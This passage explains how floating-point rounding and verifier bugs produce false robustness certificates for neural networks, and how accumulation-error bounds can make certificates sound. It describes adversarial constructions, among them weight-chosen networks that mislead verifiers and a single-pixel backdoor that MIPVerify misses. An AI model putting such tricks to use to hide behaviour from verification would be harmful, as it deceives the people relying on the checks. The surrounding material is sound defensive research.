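| (ω + 1) + 1 | ω | [ω, ω + 4] |
| (1 + 1) + ω | ω + 2 | [ω + 2, ω + 2] |

In the first order, the machine adds each 1 separately, and rounding removes it each time. The interval method rounds outwards at both steps, so its bounds contain both of the machine's possible results. In the second order, 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + ω are both exact, so the verifier does no rounding and its interval contains only ω + 2.

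Suppose the verifier adds in the second order and the machine in the first. The verifier's bounds are correct and perfectly tight for the ideal network, yet the machine's result lies outside them. Interval arithmetic is therefore theoretically sound but not practically sound in any environment where the order of addition can differ from the verifier's.

Two more terms turn the example into a false certificate. Take the constant function

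f = 1 + 1 + ω − ω − 1

The exact value of f is 1, so the property f ≥ 0 holds. A verifier that adds from left to right obtains the bounds [1, 1] and certifies the property. A machine that starts from ω rounds ω + 1 to ω twice, then computes ω − ω = 0 and 0 − 1 = −1, so the deployed function violates the property.

The error has no upper limit. With a thousand 1s instead of two, a machine that adds them to ω one at a time rounds each one away, while a verifier that adds them together first gets a result 1,000 larger. A large weight in the next layer can multiply that difference. A fixed safety margin on the output, the same for every network, would therefore not restore soundness.

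Some verifiers do widen their bounds to allow for the machine's rounding. The best-known is GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly that runs on graphics processors. Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, claim that it is sound for floating-point arithmetic and captures all results possible under different rounding modes and orders of execution. Szász and colleagues' result contradicts claims of this kind. Murray, who compared a later certifier with GPUPoly, examined GPUPoly's source code and reports that it moves each product outwards by one unit in the last digit and then adds the products with outward rounding. It makes no separate allowance for the machine's additions. Murray takes the claim about the order of additions as given.

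The rule is just sufficient for the example's terms, 1, 1 and ω. Moving ω down by one unit gives ω − 1, and the lower bound is then ω, the smallest result the machine can produce. The rule fails for four 1s and ω. If the verifier adds the 1s first, its lower bound is ω + 2, but a machine that starts from ω still returns ω. This happens because the rule allows for only one rounding per term, while in an unfavourable order a large term goes through as many roundings as there are additions.

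### Why more precise methods inherit the problem

Linear-bound methods such as CROWN and DeepPoly get their precision by tracking the connections between neurons. In the example, every term is a constant, so there are no connections to track, and the method has to compute the same sum in its own order.

Linear bounds can even hide the rounding error caused by large intermediate values. Suppose two neurons always have the same value v, and the next layer multiplies one by ω and the other by −ω. When the verifier substitutes backwards, it adds the two coefficients and gets zero, so both terms disappear before it evaluates anything. The computer running the network still has to compute ωv and include it in the sum, and if ωv is large, smaller terms can be lost to rounding. Plain interval bounds would at least include the large terms, and for some orders of summation they would widen accordingly.

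Zonotope methods are a third family. A zonotope describes a neuron's possible values as a centre plus a weighted sum of unknowns, each between −1 and 1:

c + g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + … + gₖeₖ

The method represents how neurons' values are related by letting neurons share unknowns. A linear layer turns the vector of centres c into Wc + b, which the verifier computes as an ordinary sum with outward rounding. If the inputs to a sum are constant, all the weights g are zero and only the centre remains. The zonotope bounds are then the same as the interval bounds and fail on the same example.

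Branch and bound cannot fix this either, because the example has only one input value and no unstable ReLU, so there is nothing to split. Even a mixed-integer solver using exact arithmetic would correctly prove that f = 1. All these methods gain precision by approximating the ideal network's output more closely, but the deployed network's output may differ from it.

A verifier might try to find one standard order that always gives bounds wide enough for all the others, for example by sorting the terms first. Szász and colleagues explain that sorting does not solve the problem. Each of the four obvious rules fails on a sum of three or four terms:

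| Sorting rule | Terms in sorted order | Interval bounds | Result in another order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest magnitude first | 1, 1, ω | [ω + 2, ω + 2] | ω |
| Largest magnitude first | ω, −ω, 1, 1 | [2, 2] | 0 |
| Lowest value first | −ω, 1, 1, ω | [2, 2] | 0 |
| Highest value first | ω, −1, −1, −ω | [−2, −2] | 0 |

Adding the smallest terms first usually reduces rounding errors, but this is a disadvantage for a verifier because an order with little rounding gives narrow bounds. Adding the largest magnitudes first gives wide bounds for 1, 1 and ω, but if the large terms cancel immediately, the small ones are not rounded away. The last two rules fail because the format can exactly represent the numbers reached by moving from ω or −ω towards zero. A machine that instead computes ((ω + 1) + 1) − ω loses both 1s to rounding and returns 0.

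### How hard is it to find the worst order?

Without a standard order of addition, a verifier that computes exact bounds would have to find the orders that give the smallest and largest results. There are too many possible orders to try them all. Three terms can be added in three ways, if a + b counts as the same as b + a. Ten terms can be added in 34,459,425 ways. For a neuron that takes all 784 pixels of an MNIST image as input, there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ ways.

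Szász and colleagues conjecture that finding the extreme order is NP-hard, which would mean that no efficient method exists for all cases unless P = NP. They base this on a theorem about a related problem. Kao and Wang, in *Linear-Time Approximation Algorithms for Computing Numerical Summation with Provably Small Errors*, studied how to choose the order with the smallest guaranteed error. Adding n numbers produces n − 1 intermediate sums I₁, I₂ and so on, counting the final total. To a close approximation, the rounding error is at most

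u (|I₁| + |I₂| + … + |Iₙ₋₁|)

where u is the unit roundoff. Consider 1, 1, ω and −ω once more. Cancelling the large terms first gives the intermediate sums 0, 1 and 2, so the error is at most 3u, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. Adding the 1s to ω first gives two intermediate sums of about ω, and the bound rises to about 2. That is also the actual error in this order, because the machine returns 0 and the exact sum is 2.

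Kao and Wang proved that finding the order of addition with the smallest error bound is NP-hard when the numbers have mixed signs. Their proof uses 3-Partition, an NP-complete problem that asks whether 3m whole numbers can be divided into m groups of three with equal totals. They add m copies of a large negative number and m copies of a small positive one, so that a group with the right total cancels exactly against one number of each kind. The error bound reaches a certain minimum only if every group cancels, so an efficient method for finding the best order would also solve 3-Partition.

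The theorem makes the conjecture plausible but does not prove it. Kao and Wang minimise a bound on the error, while a verifier would need the extreme values of the rounded result. Their proof requires numbers of mixed sign; if all the numbers have the same sign, a standard algorithm finds the best order quickly. Even with mixed signs, they give a fast method whose error bound exceeds the best possible by a factor that grows only logarithmically in n.

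Exact verification of ReLU networks is already NP-complete, because it has to consider a whole set of inputs. For a single input, computing the ideal network's output takes one forward pass. If the conjecture is true, finding the exact range of the deployed network's outputs would be NP-hard even for one neuron and one input, whenever the environment allows any order of addition.

Real environments usually allow far fewer orders. A particular kernel on a particular GPU normally adds in one fixed order, and if that order is known, the verifier doesn't need to search. If the order is unknown, a verifier can avoid the search by using an error allowance that is valid for every order, although the resulting bounds are looser. Szász also reports that two new verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, can bound the rounding errors in networks like those in the experiment below. Both were still being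 prepared for publication in February 2026. The conjecture is therefore about the computation needed for exact answers, and doesn't settle how good a faster, approximate method can be.

### The experiment

To test existing verifiers, Szász and colleagues took a classifier of MNIST digits and added neurons whose values depend on the precision or the order of the additions. One variant uses the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, whose result depends on precision. Others depend on order, on the same principle as the sum of 1, 1 and ω. The added neurons change the classifier's answer in some environments but not in others.

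The researchers ran the networks in eight execution environments, all on one machine. With the same weights and images, the network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly where the added neurons had no effect and 0.11% where they took effect. Random guessing among ten digits would be right about 10% of the time. The much lower accuracy is what one would expect of a network that gives a different answer from the original on almost every image.

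Szász and colleagues then ran ten verifier configurations on 100 test images. The verifiers certified a robust accuracy of up to 97% for networks that classify almost nothing correctly in some environments. Robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, so in an environment where accuracy is 0.11%, nearly all of those certificates must be false. Refuting them doesn't require searching for a carefully altered image, because the deployed network already misclassifies the original image at the centre of the certified ball.

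The experiment tested soundness, which is a claim about every network and every input. A single false certificate refutes that claim, and the experiment produced many from ordinary test images. Its sample of 100 images from one dataset would be a poor basis for estimating how often certificates fail in practice.

The hardest variant, Order3, changed its behaviour in none of the eight environments. Szász and colleagues still count it against the verifiers, because a different order of the same additions would trigger the change, and a practically sound verifier has to cover every order that could occur in deployment. Whether this is fair depends on E. If E includes any order of addition, a certificate for Order3 is false. If E consists only of the eight tested environments, the experiment gives no reason to call the certificate false, since the network never misbehaved in them on the tested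 images. The Order3 result therefore shows that the verifiers ignore possible orders, whereas the other variants actually failed on an existing machine.

### Does it matter without an attacker?

The experiment used networks with weights chosen to mislead a verifier rather than learned through training, so the attack requires control over the weights. This is a real restriction when an organisation trains and verifies its own networks, but a much weaker one when it gets a network from an outside supplier and relies on a certificate to decide whether the network is safe to use.

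The construction is also easy to spot, as Szász and colleagues concede, because it needs weights such as 2²⁴ (about 17 million) or 2⁵³ (about 9 × 10¹⁵) next to ordinary ones. A deployer could check the largest weights in the file and reject networks that contain such values. But this test would be separate from the verifier's proof, and it would need its own argument about which weights are small enough to be harmless. In the experiment, the verifiers certified the networks despite these weights.

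Murray provides the best evidence on how much depends on the attacker. He tested a certifier that computes in exact arithmetic and that its developers had proved correct for the ideal network. For three naturally trained image classifiers, he searched around the certified test images for other valid images that the 32-bit network would classify differently. He found none at the radii normally used for these networks. He then changed the biases of the MNIST network so that large values cancelled in exact arithmetic but left rounding errors in 32 bits. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, he found a counterexample within the certified radius. In altered versions of the other two classifiers, he found counterexamples to 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates.

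These failures occurred even though Murray's machine followed the floating-point standard throughout, so they did not require unusual hardware or an unknown order of addition. The natural networks were safer because their rounding errors were very small and most of their certificates had slack to spare. The certifier checked neither the errors nor whether the slack could absorb them, so its calculations gave no way to tell the natural networks from the altered ones.

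Finding no counterexamples is also weaker evidence than a proof. Murray's search was incomplete, so it could have missed some. It used 32-bit arithmetic, and each rounding error can be about 65,000 times larger in BF16, so slack that absorbs 32-bit errors may be too small for BF16. To rely on rounding being harmless in natural networks, a deployer would need a bound on the rounding error for the particular network and number format.

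Murray describes several existing verifiers, including DeepPoly, as sound for floating-point execution. This seems to conflict with the claim by Szász and colleagues that every state-of-the-art verifier they know of fails, but much of the disagreement is about which execution the proof has to cover. Murray's own proofs assume that every operation follows a stated rounding model. He leaves fused operators, hardware-specific kernels and reduced-precision accelerators to future work, and cites Szász and colleagues for the point that a mismatch between these and the assumed arithmetic undermines any verifier.

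## When have certificates turned out to be false?

False certificates occur even for networks that nobody has tampered with. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, trained an ordinary classifier of MNIST digits. For each of 9,671 test images, they found a slightly altered version that the network classified differently. They then used a verifier based on mixed-integer programming to check whether the network was robust to changes of exactly that size. By their measurements, the verifier should have certified none of the images, but it certified 1,531.

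False certificates can result from rounding in the deployed network, rounding in the verifier, or programming mistakes in the verifier. A better verifier can avoid its own rounding errors and mistakes, but it cannot change how the deployed network rounds.

### Rounding in the deployed network

Rounding is most likely to falsify a certificate when the property only just holds. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, devised a search for such cases. They tested MIPVerify, the verifier that Tjeng and colleagues built on their mixed-integer encoding, with two networks trained to be robust. One classified MNIST digits and the other CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The search leaves the weights alone and changes only the image:

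1. Darken a test image by multiplying every pixel by the same factor. A binary search finds a factor at which the verifier still certifies the image, although it no longer does so at a factor less than 10⁻⁷ smaller.
2. Find the input with the smallest margin in the certified region. To do this, subtract a small amount from the margin and ask the verifier for a counterexample, adjusting the amount until it is only just large enough for one to exist.
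3. Make random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to small patches of this input, without leaving the certified region, and keep each change that lowers the margin on the real machine. If the margin falls below zero, the certificate is false.

The last step works because rounding makes the margin fluctuate. Jia and Rinard changed one pixel by up to a millionth, too little to switch any ReLU on or off. The ideal network's scores would have changed linearly, but the deployed network's jumped irregularly.

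They tried 32 images from each dataset with five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch, and found counterexamples in 82 of the 320 cases:

| Convolution method | MNIST (of 32) | CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, PyTorch's default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd's method | 7 | 25 |

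The verifier, weights and darkened images were the same in every row, so the differences come mainly from how the network ran. Winograd's method, which rounds at additional points, produced the most failures. In the other 238 cases, either the verifier ran out of time before the search had narrowed the margin enough, or rounding could not close the remaining gap.

This attack failed against CROWN, which certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds are too loose to prove a property that barely holds. Jia and Rinard could make CROWN issue a false certificate only by choosing the network's weights. They set one neuron's bias so that the largest value it could reach before its ReLU was exactly zero, and CROWN certified that the neuron never became active. CROWN's calculation merges layers whose ReLUs are always active into a single matrix, while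 the deployed network applies the layers one after another, so the two round differently. For some inputs, rounding in the deployed network raised the neuron's value slightly above zero, which changed the network's answer.

Lipschitz-based certificates are loose too, because they assume that the margin falls as fast as it could anywhere. One might therefore expect them to survive rounding. Murray tested this with the certifier from *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. Since this certifier makes no rounding errors of its own, a false certificate should arise only from rounding in the deployed network. Such a certificate can fail at an input x′ near x only if

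rounding error at x + rounding error at x′ > slack + excess

The errors are those in the two margins. The slack is margin − L·ε, the amount by which x passed the check. The excess is L·ε minus the margin's actual decrease from x to x′.

Murray looked for cases where the right-hand side is almost zero. He used a standard attack to push a test image across the decision boundary, then repeatedly halved the gap between the original and altered images to get close to the boundary. He found counterexamples for all three 32-bit networks he tested, stopping at 30 for each. The certified radii in these cases were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. The radii normally used for these networks are at least 70,000 times larger: 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 0.141 for CIFAR-10.

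The number format strongly affects these figures. When Murray ran the same networks in FP16, the counterexamples appeared at radii between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³. FP16 rounds about 8,000 times more coarsely than the 32-bit format, and the radii grew by a similar factor. BF16 rounds eight times more coarsely than FP16. Murray did not test it, but if the trend continued, counterexamples would appear at radii of up to about 0.07, half the usual radius for CIFAR-10.

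At the usual radii, Murray refuted certificates only for the networks with altered biases, including 204 on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10. The alteration works because biases do not affect the Lipschitz constant. Suppose the last hidden layer produces the vector h, and the output layer computes Wh + c. An adversary adds a large constant B to every entry of h and changes the output bias to compensate:

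W(h + B·1) + (c − B·W1) = Wh + c

Here 1 is a vector of ones. In exact arithmetic, the scores stay the same apart from a small effect on neurons that used to be inactive. The Lipschitz constant does not change, because it limits the difference between two outputs, and adding the same amount to both leaves that difference unchanged. The certifier therefore gives almost the same answers.

In 32-bit arithmetic, the alteration causes large rounding errors. Murray used B = 10⁶ for MNIST, and consecutive 32-bit numbers near a million are 1/16 apart. Adding B therefore rounds each entry of h to the nearest sixteenth, and subtracting B's contribution later cannot restore the lost digits. Multiplying by W adds further errors. Together, these errors made the difference between the ideal and deployed outputs about a million times larger, while the slack in the certificates hardly changed. Murray's repaired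 check requires enough slack to cover the rounding error, and it rejects every certificate that his searches refuted.

A network's answer to the same input can change between runs if the order of additions varies. In *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025), Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues studied this in networks that classify linked items, such as scientific papers that cite one another. The standard software for these networks uses atomic additions, whose order can vary. The researchers used a second program to multiply large matrices on the same GPU, and tuned the size of the matrices to disturb the order. For some inputs, this changed the network's answer in at least 75% of 1,000 runs.

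Few inputs were this sensitive. With the second program running, the average number of correct answers fell from 405 to 403 out of 500, less than the difference between separately trained copies of the network. The effect was larger on inputs that an attack had moved towards the decision boundary. Shanmugavelu and colleagues estimate that standard tests can overestimate robustness by up to 4.6%.

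In a simple linear classifier, 1,000 runs on an H100 shifted the score by at most 0.9 × 10⁻⁹, while directly trying the possible orders of operations gave shifts of up to 3 × 10⁻⁹. An input with a margin between these two values would pass all 1,000 runs but could still fail under an order that none of them used. This suggests that repeated runs are a poor way to check a verifier. The experiment did not test a verifier, however, so its results are not examples of false certificates.

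### Rounding in the verifier

In the counterexample by Szász and colleagues, the machine loses a term that the verifier keeps. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, had earlier built a network with the opposite fault. One of its neurons computes

ReLU(ωb − ω + 1)

where b is another neuron's output, between 0 and 1, and ω is at least 2⁵⁴. If b = 1, the correct result is 1. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets this right. MIPVerify passes the problem to a general-purpose solver, which rearranges the calculation by rules that are often a trade secret. If the solver adds the 1 to ω first, rounding removes it, and the neuron appears to be always zero. Zombori and colleagues tried three solvers, and all of them made this error in every setting tested.

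A verifier that wrongly treats a neuron as always off can miss a backdoor, which is behaviour triggered by a secret pattern in the input. Tjeng and colleagues had used the verifier MIPVerify on an MNIST classifier and found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images. Zombori and colleagues added a backdoor to that classifier. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the altered network adds one to its answer, so a 3 becomes a 4. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, so the backdoor doesn't affect test accuracy. But the verifier allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1, which is enough to trigger the backdoor in any image. MIPVerify should therefore have reported adversarial examples for every test image. It again reported 4.38%, so about 96% of the images received a false certificate.

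In brief tests of other verifiers on the same network, Neurify wrongly returned "safe" for all 1,000 images, and nnenum did for 180 of 980. RefinePoly, which combines DeepPoly with a mixed-integer solver, did for 33 of 980. Rounding may not explain all of these failures, because Neurify's bounds included infinite and undefined values, which suggests a programming mistake.

Jin and colleagues looked for smaller errors, in the certified radius itself. The simplest case is a linear classifier, which chooses between two classes by the sign of w·x + b. Its exact robustness radius is the distance from x to the decision boundary:

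R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

If a computer rounds R up, even in the 13th decimal place, the certified ball extends slightly past the boundary. An ordinary attack is unlikely to find an input in such a thin layer. Jin and colleagues moved from x towards the boundary by exactly the computed radius, then tried thousands of neighbouring floating-point inputs. They trained 45 linear classifiers, each separating two digits, and found false certificates for 44 of them. For the most vulnerable classifier, the search succeeded on 23% of the test images.

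Most of these successes depend on how the researchers measured distance, because the computer also rounds the length of the change. When they used an upper bound on the true length, they refuted certificates for only 11 of the 45 classifiers and for at most 0.16% of the images. They did not repeat this stricter test on neural networks, so some of the 1,531 altered images may lie just outside the certified ball, and the number of strictly false certificates could be much lower.

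Subtracting a fixed safety allowance from the radius is not a general solution, because the error can be very large. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier with such large numbers that the error in its radius reached about 1,000. Interval arithmetic works better. The certifier computes a lower and an upper limit for the radius and reports the lower one. In their tests on random linear classifiers, this reduced the attack's success rate to zero.

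Rounding is coarser in zero-knowledge certification, which lets a company prove that its network is robust without revealing the weights. The company runs a verifier on the network and proves cryptographically that each step followed the rules. The cryptography works with whole numbers in a limited range, so the system multiplies each weight by a scale factor and rounds the result. Baluta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Azkaban* that earlier systems overlooked the resulting errors. Nobody could forge a proof in those systems, but a company that followed the rules could still certify a property that its network lacked. Their own system uses interval bounds that allow for the rounding.

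In *Certified but Private*, Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) present PANDA, a faster system that lacks this guarantee. It can prove CROWN's bounds for a network with 2.9 million parameters in about five minutes, but the proof covers only the whole-number version of the calculation. They assume that the rounding does little harm, and report that PANDA certified every image that CROWN had certified. However, they ran PANDA only on images that CROWN had already certified, so the test could reveal missing certificates but not certificates that PANDA should have refused.

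### Programming mistakes

A verifier can also be wrong because of an ordinary bug. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* reports two bugs in the earlier Lipschitz certifier by Leino and colleagues, which also rounded some constants to zero. One bug produced wrong Lipschitz constants for layers with small weights. The paper exploits it by taking an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halving the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next. These changes cancel, so the network's answers stayed the same, but the certifier's constants became far too small. The certifier then reported a verified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58, about five times the usual radius. An attack found counterexamples for 8,682 of the certified images. An adversary can exploit this bug by choosing only the initial weights, even if someone else then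 trains the network to be robust.

An attacker can exploit the other bug without controlling the weights. The certifier accepted any output whose scores were all equal, at any radius, although the smallest change can decide the answer in a tie. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that produces a tie, and the researchers found such inputs for three image classifiers.

Jia and Rinard cite reports that two other verifiers, Reluplex and MIPVerify, occasionally gave wrong results on large benchmarks without anyone attacking them. MIPVerify also sometimes returned "not a number" for pruned networks, which have had some of their connections removed.

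In the annual verification competition in 2025, a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. But the organisers usually do not know the correct answers in advance. Kaulen and colleagues explain that when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample. The organisers then run the network on that input with onnxruntime, a standard program for running ONNX files. A false certificate therefore loses points only if another tool finds a counterexample, and otherwise it earns 10 points as a correct proof. Because onnxruntime rounds its results, the organisers judge proofs about the ideal, unrounded network by the behaviour of one deployed version.

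Testers can avoid this reliance on other tools by planting the counterexamples themselves, as in soundness benchmarks. The backdoored MNIST network can serve the same purpose, because its builders know that every test image has a counterexample. With the trigger in a single pixel, one standard attack found counterexamples for over 30% of the images and another for over 90%. When Zombori and colleagues replaced the pixel with a pattern of nine, both success rates fell below 3%, the same as for the original network. If a verifier certifies one of these images, testers know the certificate is false, even if no other tool can find the counterexample.

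### Proofs that a small program can check

Tests can reveal mistakes but cannot show that none remain. Checking the verifier's proof with a simpler program is a stronger safeguard. This is practical for branch and bound, which can keep splitting the problem until every case contains only linear constraints, because a short calculation can show that such constraints have no solution.

The earlier example, y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x) with x between 0.4 and 0.6, shows how this works. A counterexample to y ≤ 0.3 would need y > 0.3. In the case 2x − 1 ≥ 0, the output is y = 2x − 1, and the proof consists of a multiplier for each of three constraints:

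2 × (x ≤ 0.6),  1 × (y = 2x − 1),  1 × (0.3 < y)

Adding the inequalities gives 2x + y + 0.3 < 2x + y + 0.2, or 0.3 < 0.2, which is impossible. The proof of the other case is similar and uses x ≥ 0.4.

Farkas' lemma, a standard theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever linear constraints have no solution. Finding the cases and multipliers can take a solver a long time, but the checker only has to multiply, add and confirm that the cases cover every possibility. If a bug or rounding error led the solver to a wrong conclusion, the sums do not produce a contradiction and an exact checker rejects the proof.

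Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, outputs proofs of this kind, and both checkers that Cordeiro and colleagues describe check its proofs. The one that uses exact arithmetic dates from 2025. Its developers wrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, so that they could prove the checker correct.

An exact checker would have caught the backdoor that MIPVerify missed, because the counterexamples exist in exact arithmetic and no valid proof can exclude them. But the checker would accept a valid proof about the constant function of Szász and colleagues, since that proof concerns only the network as computed in exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that runs networks this way. The checker also does not verify that the constraints match the network. If the program that translates the ONNX file gets a layer wrong, the checker can confirm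 a valid proof about the wrong network.

A Lipschitz-based certifier is small enough that its developers can prove the whole program correct. The proof required replacing power iteration, which Leino and colleagues had used to compute spectral norms. Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a trial vector by the matrix and its transpose and measures how much the matrix stretches it. The matrix cannot stretch any vector by more than the spectral norm, so the estimate approaches the true value from below, and stopping early can make the Lipschitz constant too small.

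The verified certifier uses Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above. It relies on the Frobenius norm ‖M‖F, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. Replacing M with MᵀM squares the spectral norm, so after n replacements

spectral norm of M ≤ (‖Mₙ‖F)^(1/2ⁿ),  with M₀ = M and Mₖ₊₁ = MₖᵀMₖ

The spectral norm of a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1 is 2. The bound starts at 2.236 and falls to 2.031 after one replacement and 2.001 after two.

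This calculation took 17 minutes in exact fractions for an MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. The certifier does it once per network, and each certificate then takes about 8 milliseconds. The verified certifier certified 95.74% of the MNIST test images, 0.02 percentage points fewer than the unverified one.

### How much depends on who chose the weights?

An organisation that trains its own 32-bit network and certifies a fixed set of images at a standard radius faces little risk from rounding errors. Jia and Rinard had to tune the brightness of each image to refute certificates for unaltered networks, and Jin and colleagues had to tune the radius. The risk is greater if the system certifies each new input as it arrives, as a fast Lipschitz-based certifier can, because an attacker could then submit an image darkened to produce a false certificate. Lower-precision number formats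 also increase the risk, and careful training doesn't protect against bugs.

An outside supplier who chooses a network's weights can hide behaviour that solvers miss. Zombori and colleagues showed that the supplier can do this without the huge weights a buyer might look for. They replaced the single weight ω = 2⁵⁴ with a chain of weights that multiply to the same value, which makes the typical weight about 6.5 with 20 layers and 2.1 with 50. All three solvers still missed the hidden behaviour in at least 92% of these networks, and in every network tested with a larger ω.

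The buyer can respond by changing the weights slightly. Zombori and colleagues altered each weight at random by up to one part in a billion. This left the original classifier's accuracy at 98.11% and did not change the verifier's answer for any test image. In the backdoored network, however, the two large terms no longer cancelled. Their difference was typically in the millions, so it no longer mattered whether the solver lost the 1. The backdoor stayed off permanently in about half of the altered networks. In the rest it still worked, but the verifier could now detect it. In one such network, the verifier found the backdoor for 98.3% of the test images. A buyer who verifies and deploys the altered network is therefore much better protected against this attack.

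The same defence would not expose Murray's altered biases, because the ideal network is robust and a verifier that reasons about the ideal network has nothing to detect. The buyer would have to limit the size of the biases or bound the rounding error they cause, and both require access to the weights and biases. A buyer who receives only a zero-knowledge proof cannot inspect or alter the weights or biases, and so has to rely on the certification system's own treatment of rounding.

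## Can a certificate allow for rounding on the deployed machine?

A certificate can allow for rounding if the verifier knows a limit on how far the deployed network's output can differ from the ideal network's. Numerical analysts worked out such limits for long sums decades ago. The limits hold for every order of addition, so a verifier can use them without knowing which kernel the machine will run. Murray used them to build a complete robustness certificate. In 32-bit arithmetic, allowing for rounding this way rules out very few certificates on most of the networks he tested, but more than half on one. His method certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic.

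### One bound for every order

Each neuron computes a dot product, a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ, of its weights and its inputs. The machine rounds each of the n products and each of the n − 1 additions, and every rounding multiplies a result by some factor (1 + δ) with |δ| ≤ u. If the machine adds three products p₁, p₂ and p₃ from left to right, it returns

((p₁(1 + δ₁) + p₂(1 + δ₂))(1 + δ₄) + p₃(1 + δ₃))(1 + δ₅)

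Multiplied out, p₁ and p₂ each carry three rounding factors and p₃ carries two. A different order changes which term gets off lightly, but no order can give a term more than three factors, since each term goes through one multiplication and at most two additions. With n products, the limit is n factors. Together, n such factors can change a term by at most a proportion

γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1

and adding up the changes to all the terms gives the standard bound:

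|computed − exact| ≤ γₙ (|a₁b₁| + … + |aₙbₙ|)

The right-hand side uses absolute values because rounding errors depend on the size of the terms and remain even when the terms cancel. (Products too small for the format's normal range add a further error of at most about 2⁻¹⁵⁰ each in 32-bit arithmetic.) A fused multiply-add skips a rounding, so it also stays within the limit.

As long as n·u is small, γₙ is close to n·u. Take a neuron with 1,000 inputs whose absolute products add up to 50. In the 32-bit format, γₙ is about 6 × 10⁻⁵, so the machine's result lies within about 0.003 of the exact one. The same neuron fares very differently in other formats:

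| Format | γₙ for 1,000 terms | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 6 × 10⁻¹² |
| 32-bit | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.003 |
| FP16 | 0.63 | 31 |
| BF16 | 48 | 2,400 |

The exact sum cannot be larger than 50, so the last two figures are of little or no use.

Covering every order of addition makes the bound much looser, even in 32-bit arithmetic. If the certificate only had to cover a machine that adds the terms in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, each term would go through only ten additions, and the bound would fall from 0.003 to about 0.00003.

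### Why a loose bound is cheap

Sound verification can be practical even if finding the exact range of results over all orders of summation is NP-hard, because limits that contain the range are enough. The standard bound provides these limits for little more work than computing the sum a second time with absolute values.

The exact sum of 512 ones, ω and −ω is 512. Again, let ω = 2⁵³ and use 64-bit arithmetic. A verifier that adds the ones first makes no rounding error, so it might certify that the total is at least 256. A machine that adds the ones to ω one at a time loses all of them and returns 0.

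The standard bound prevents this false certificate. There are 514 terms, so each goes through at most 513 additions, and the absolute values add up to 2ω + 512. The error is therefore at most

513u × (2ω + 512) ≈ 1,026

and the verifier can conclude only that the machine's result lies between −514 and 1,538. That interval contains 0, so the verifier refuses to certify that the total is at least 256.

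It also fails to prove a true property. The machine's total is never negative in any order of addition, because rounding cannot take ω plus some ones below ω, or −ω plus some ones below −ω, but the bound of −514 is too loose to prove this. For a sum like this one, a practically sound verifier certifies nothing useful, and the same would be true for any network built around such sums. On ordinary networks, how much a verifier fails to certify depends on how large their rounding errors could be compared with their margins.

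### From one sum to a whole network

A Lipschitz-based certificate checks that margin > L·ε. Increasing L can't account for rounding, because rounding can move two outputs apart by a fixed amount even when their inputs are as close together as the format allows. The deployed network therefore has no useful Lipschitz constant, so Murray keeps the ideal network's L and bounds the rounding error separately. This bound has to hold at every input in the ball, because the attacker chooses which one to use.

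His certificate starts with two numbers for each layer k. The radius rₖ is at least the length of the layer's output vector in the ideal network, for every input in the ball. The deviation Dₖ is at least the distance between that vector and the one the machine computes. For a ReLU network the radii are

r₀ = ‖x‖ + ε,  rₖ = ‖Wₖ‖ rₖ₋₁ + ‖bₖ‖

where ‖Wₖ‖ is the spectral norm.

Before computing each deviation, the certifier checks for overflow, because the model of rounding by a factor (1 + δ) fails if a result exceeds the largest number in the format. The machine's input to layer k has length at most rₖ₋₁ + Dₖ₋₁, so for a neuron with weights w, the absolute products add up to at most ‖w‖(rₖ₋₁ + Dₖ₋₁). The certifier checks that this bound, with an allowance for rounding and the bias, stays below the format's maximum. It also checks the largest single product.

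If the layer passes, the deviation follows from the one before:

Dₖ = αₖDₖ₋₁ + βₖ,  with D₀ = 0

αₖ = ‖Wₖ‖ + γₙ₊₁ ‖|Wₖ|‖

βₖ = γₙ₊₁ ‖|Wₖ|‖ rₖ₋₁ + u‖bₖ‖

n is the number of inputs to the layer, and |Wₖ| is the weight matrix with its minus signs removed. αₖ bounds how much the layer can magnify the error it receives, and βₖ is the new error it adds. The subscript is n + 1 because adding the bias rounds each sum once more. βₖ also has a tiny term for very small products. Checking a layer for overflow requires the previous layer's deviation, and computing a layer's deviation requires its own overflow check, so the certifier works through the network one layer at a time.

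The last layer needs slightly different treatment because the margin between two scores matters there. The machine rounds the two scores separately, and the errors may have opposite signs, so the certifier has to add their sizes. The result, E(ρ), is the largest possible rounding error in the margin for any input within distance ρ of x.

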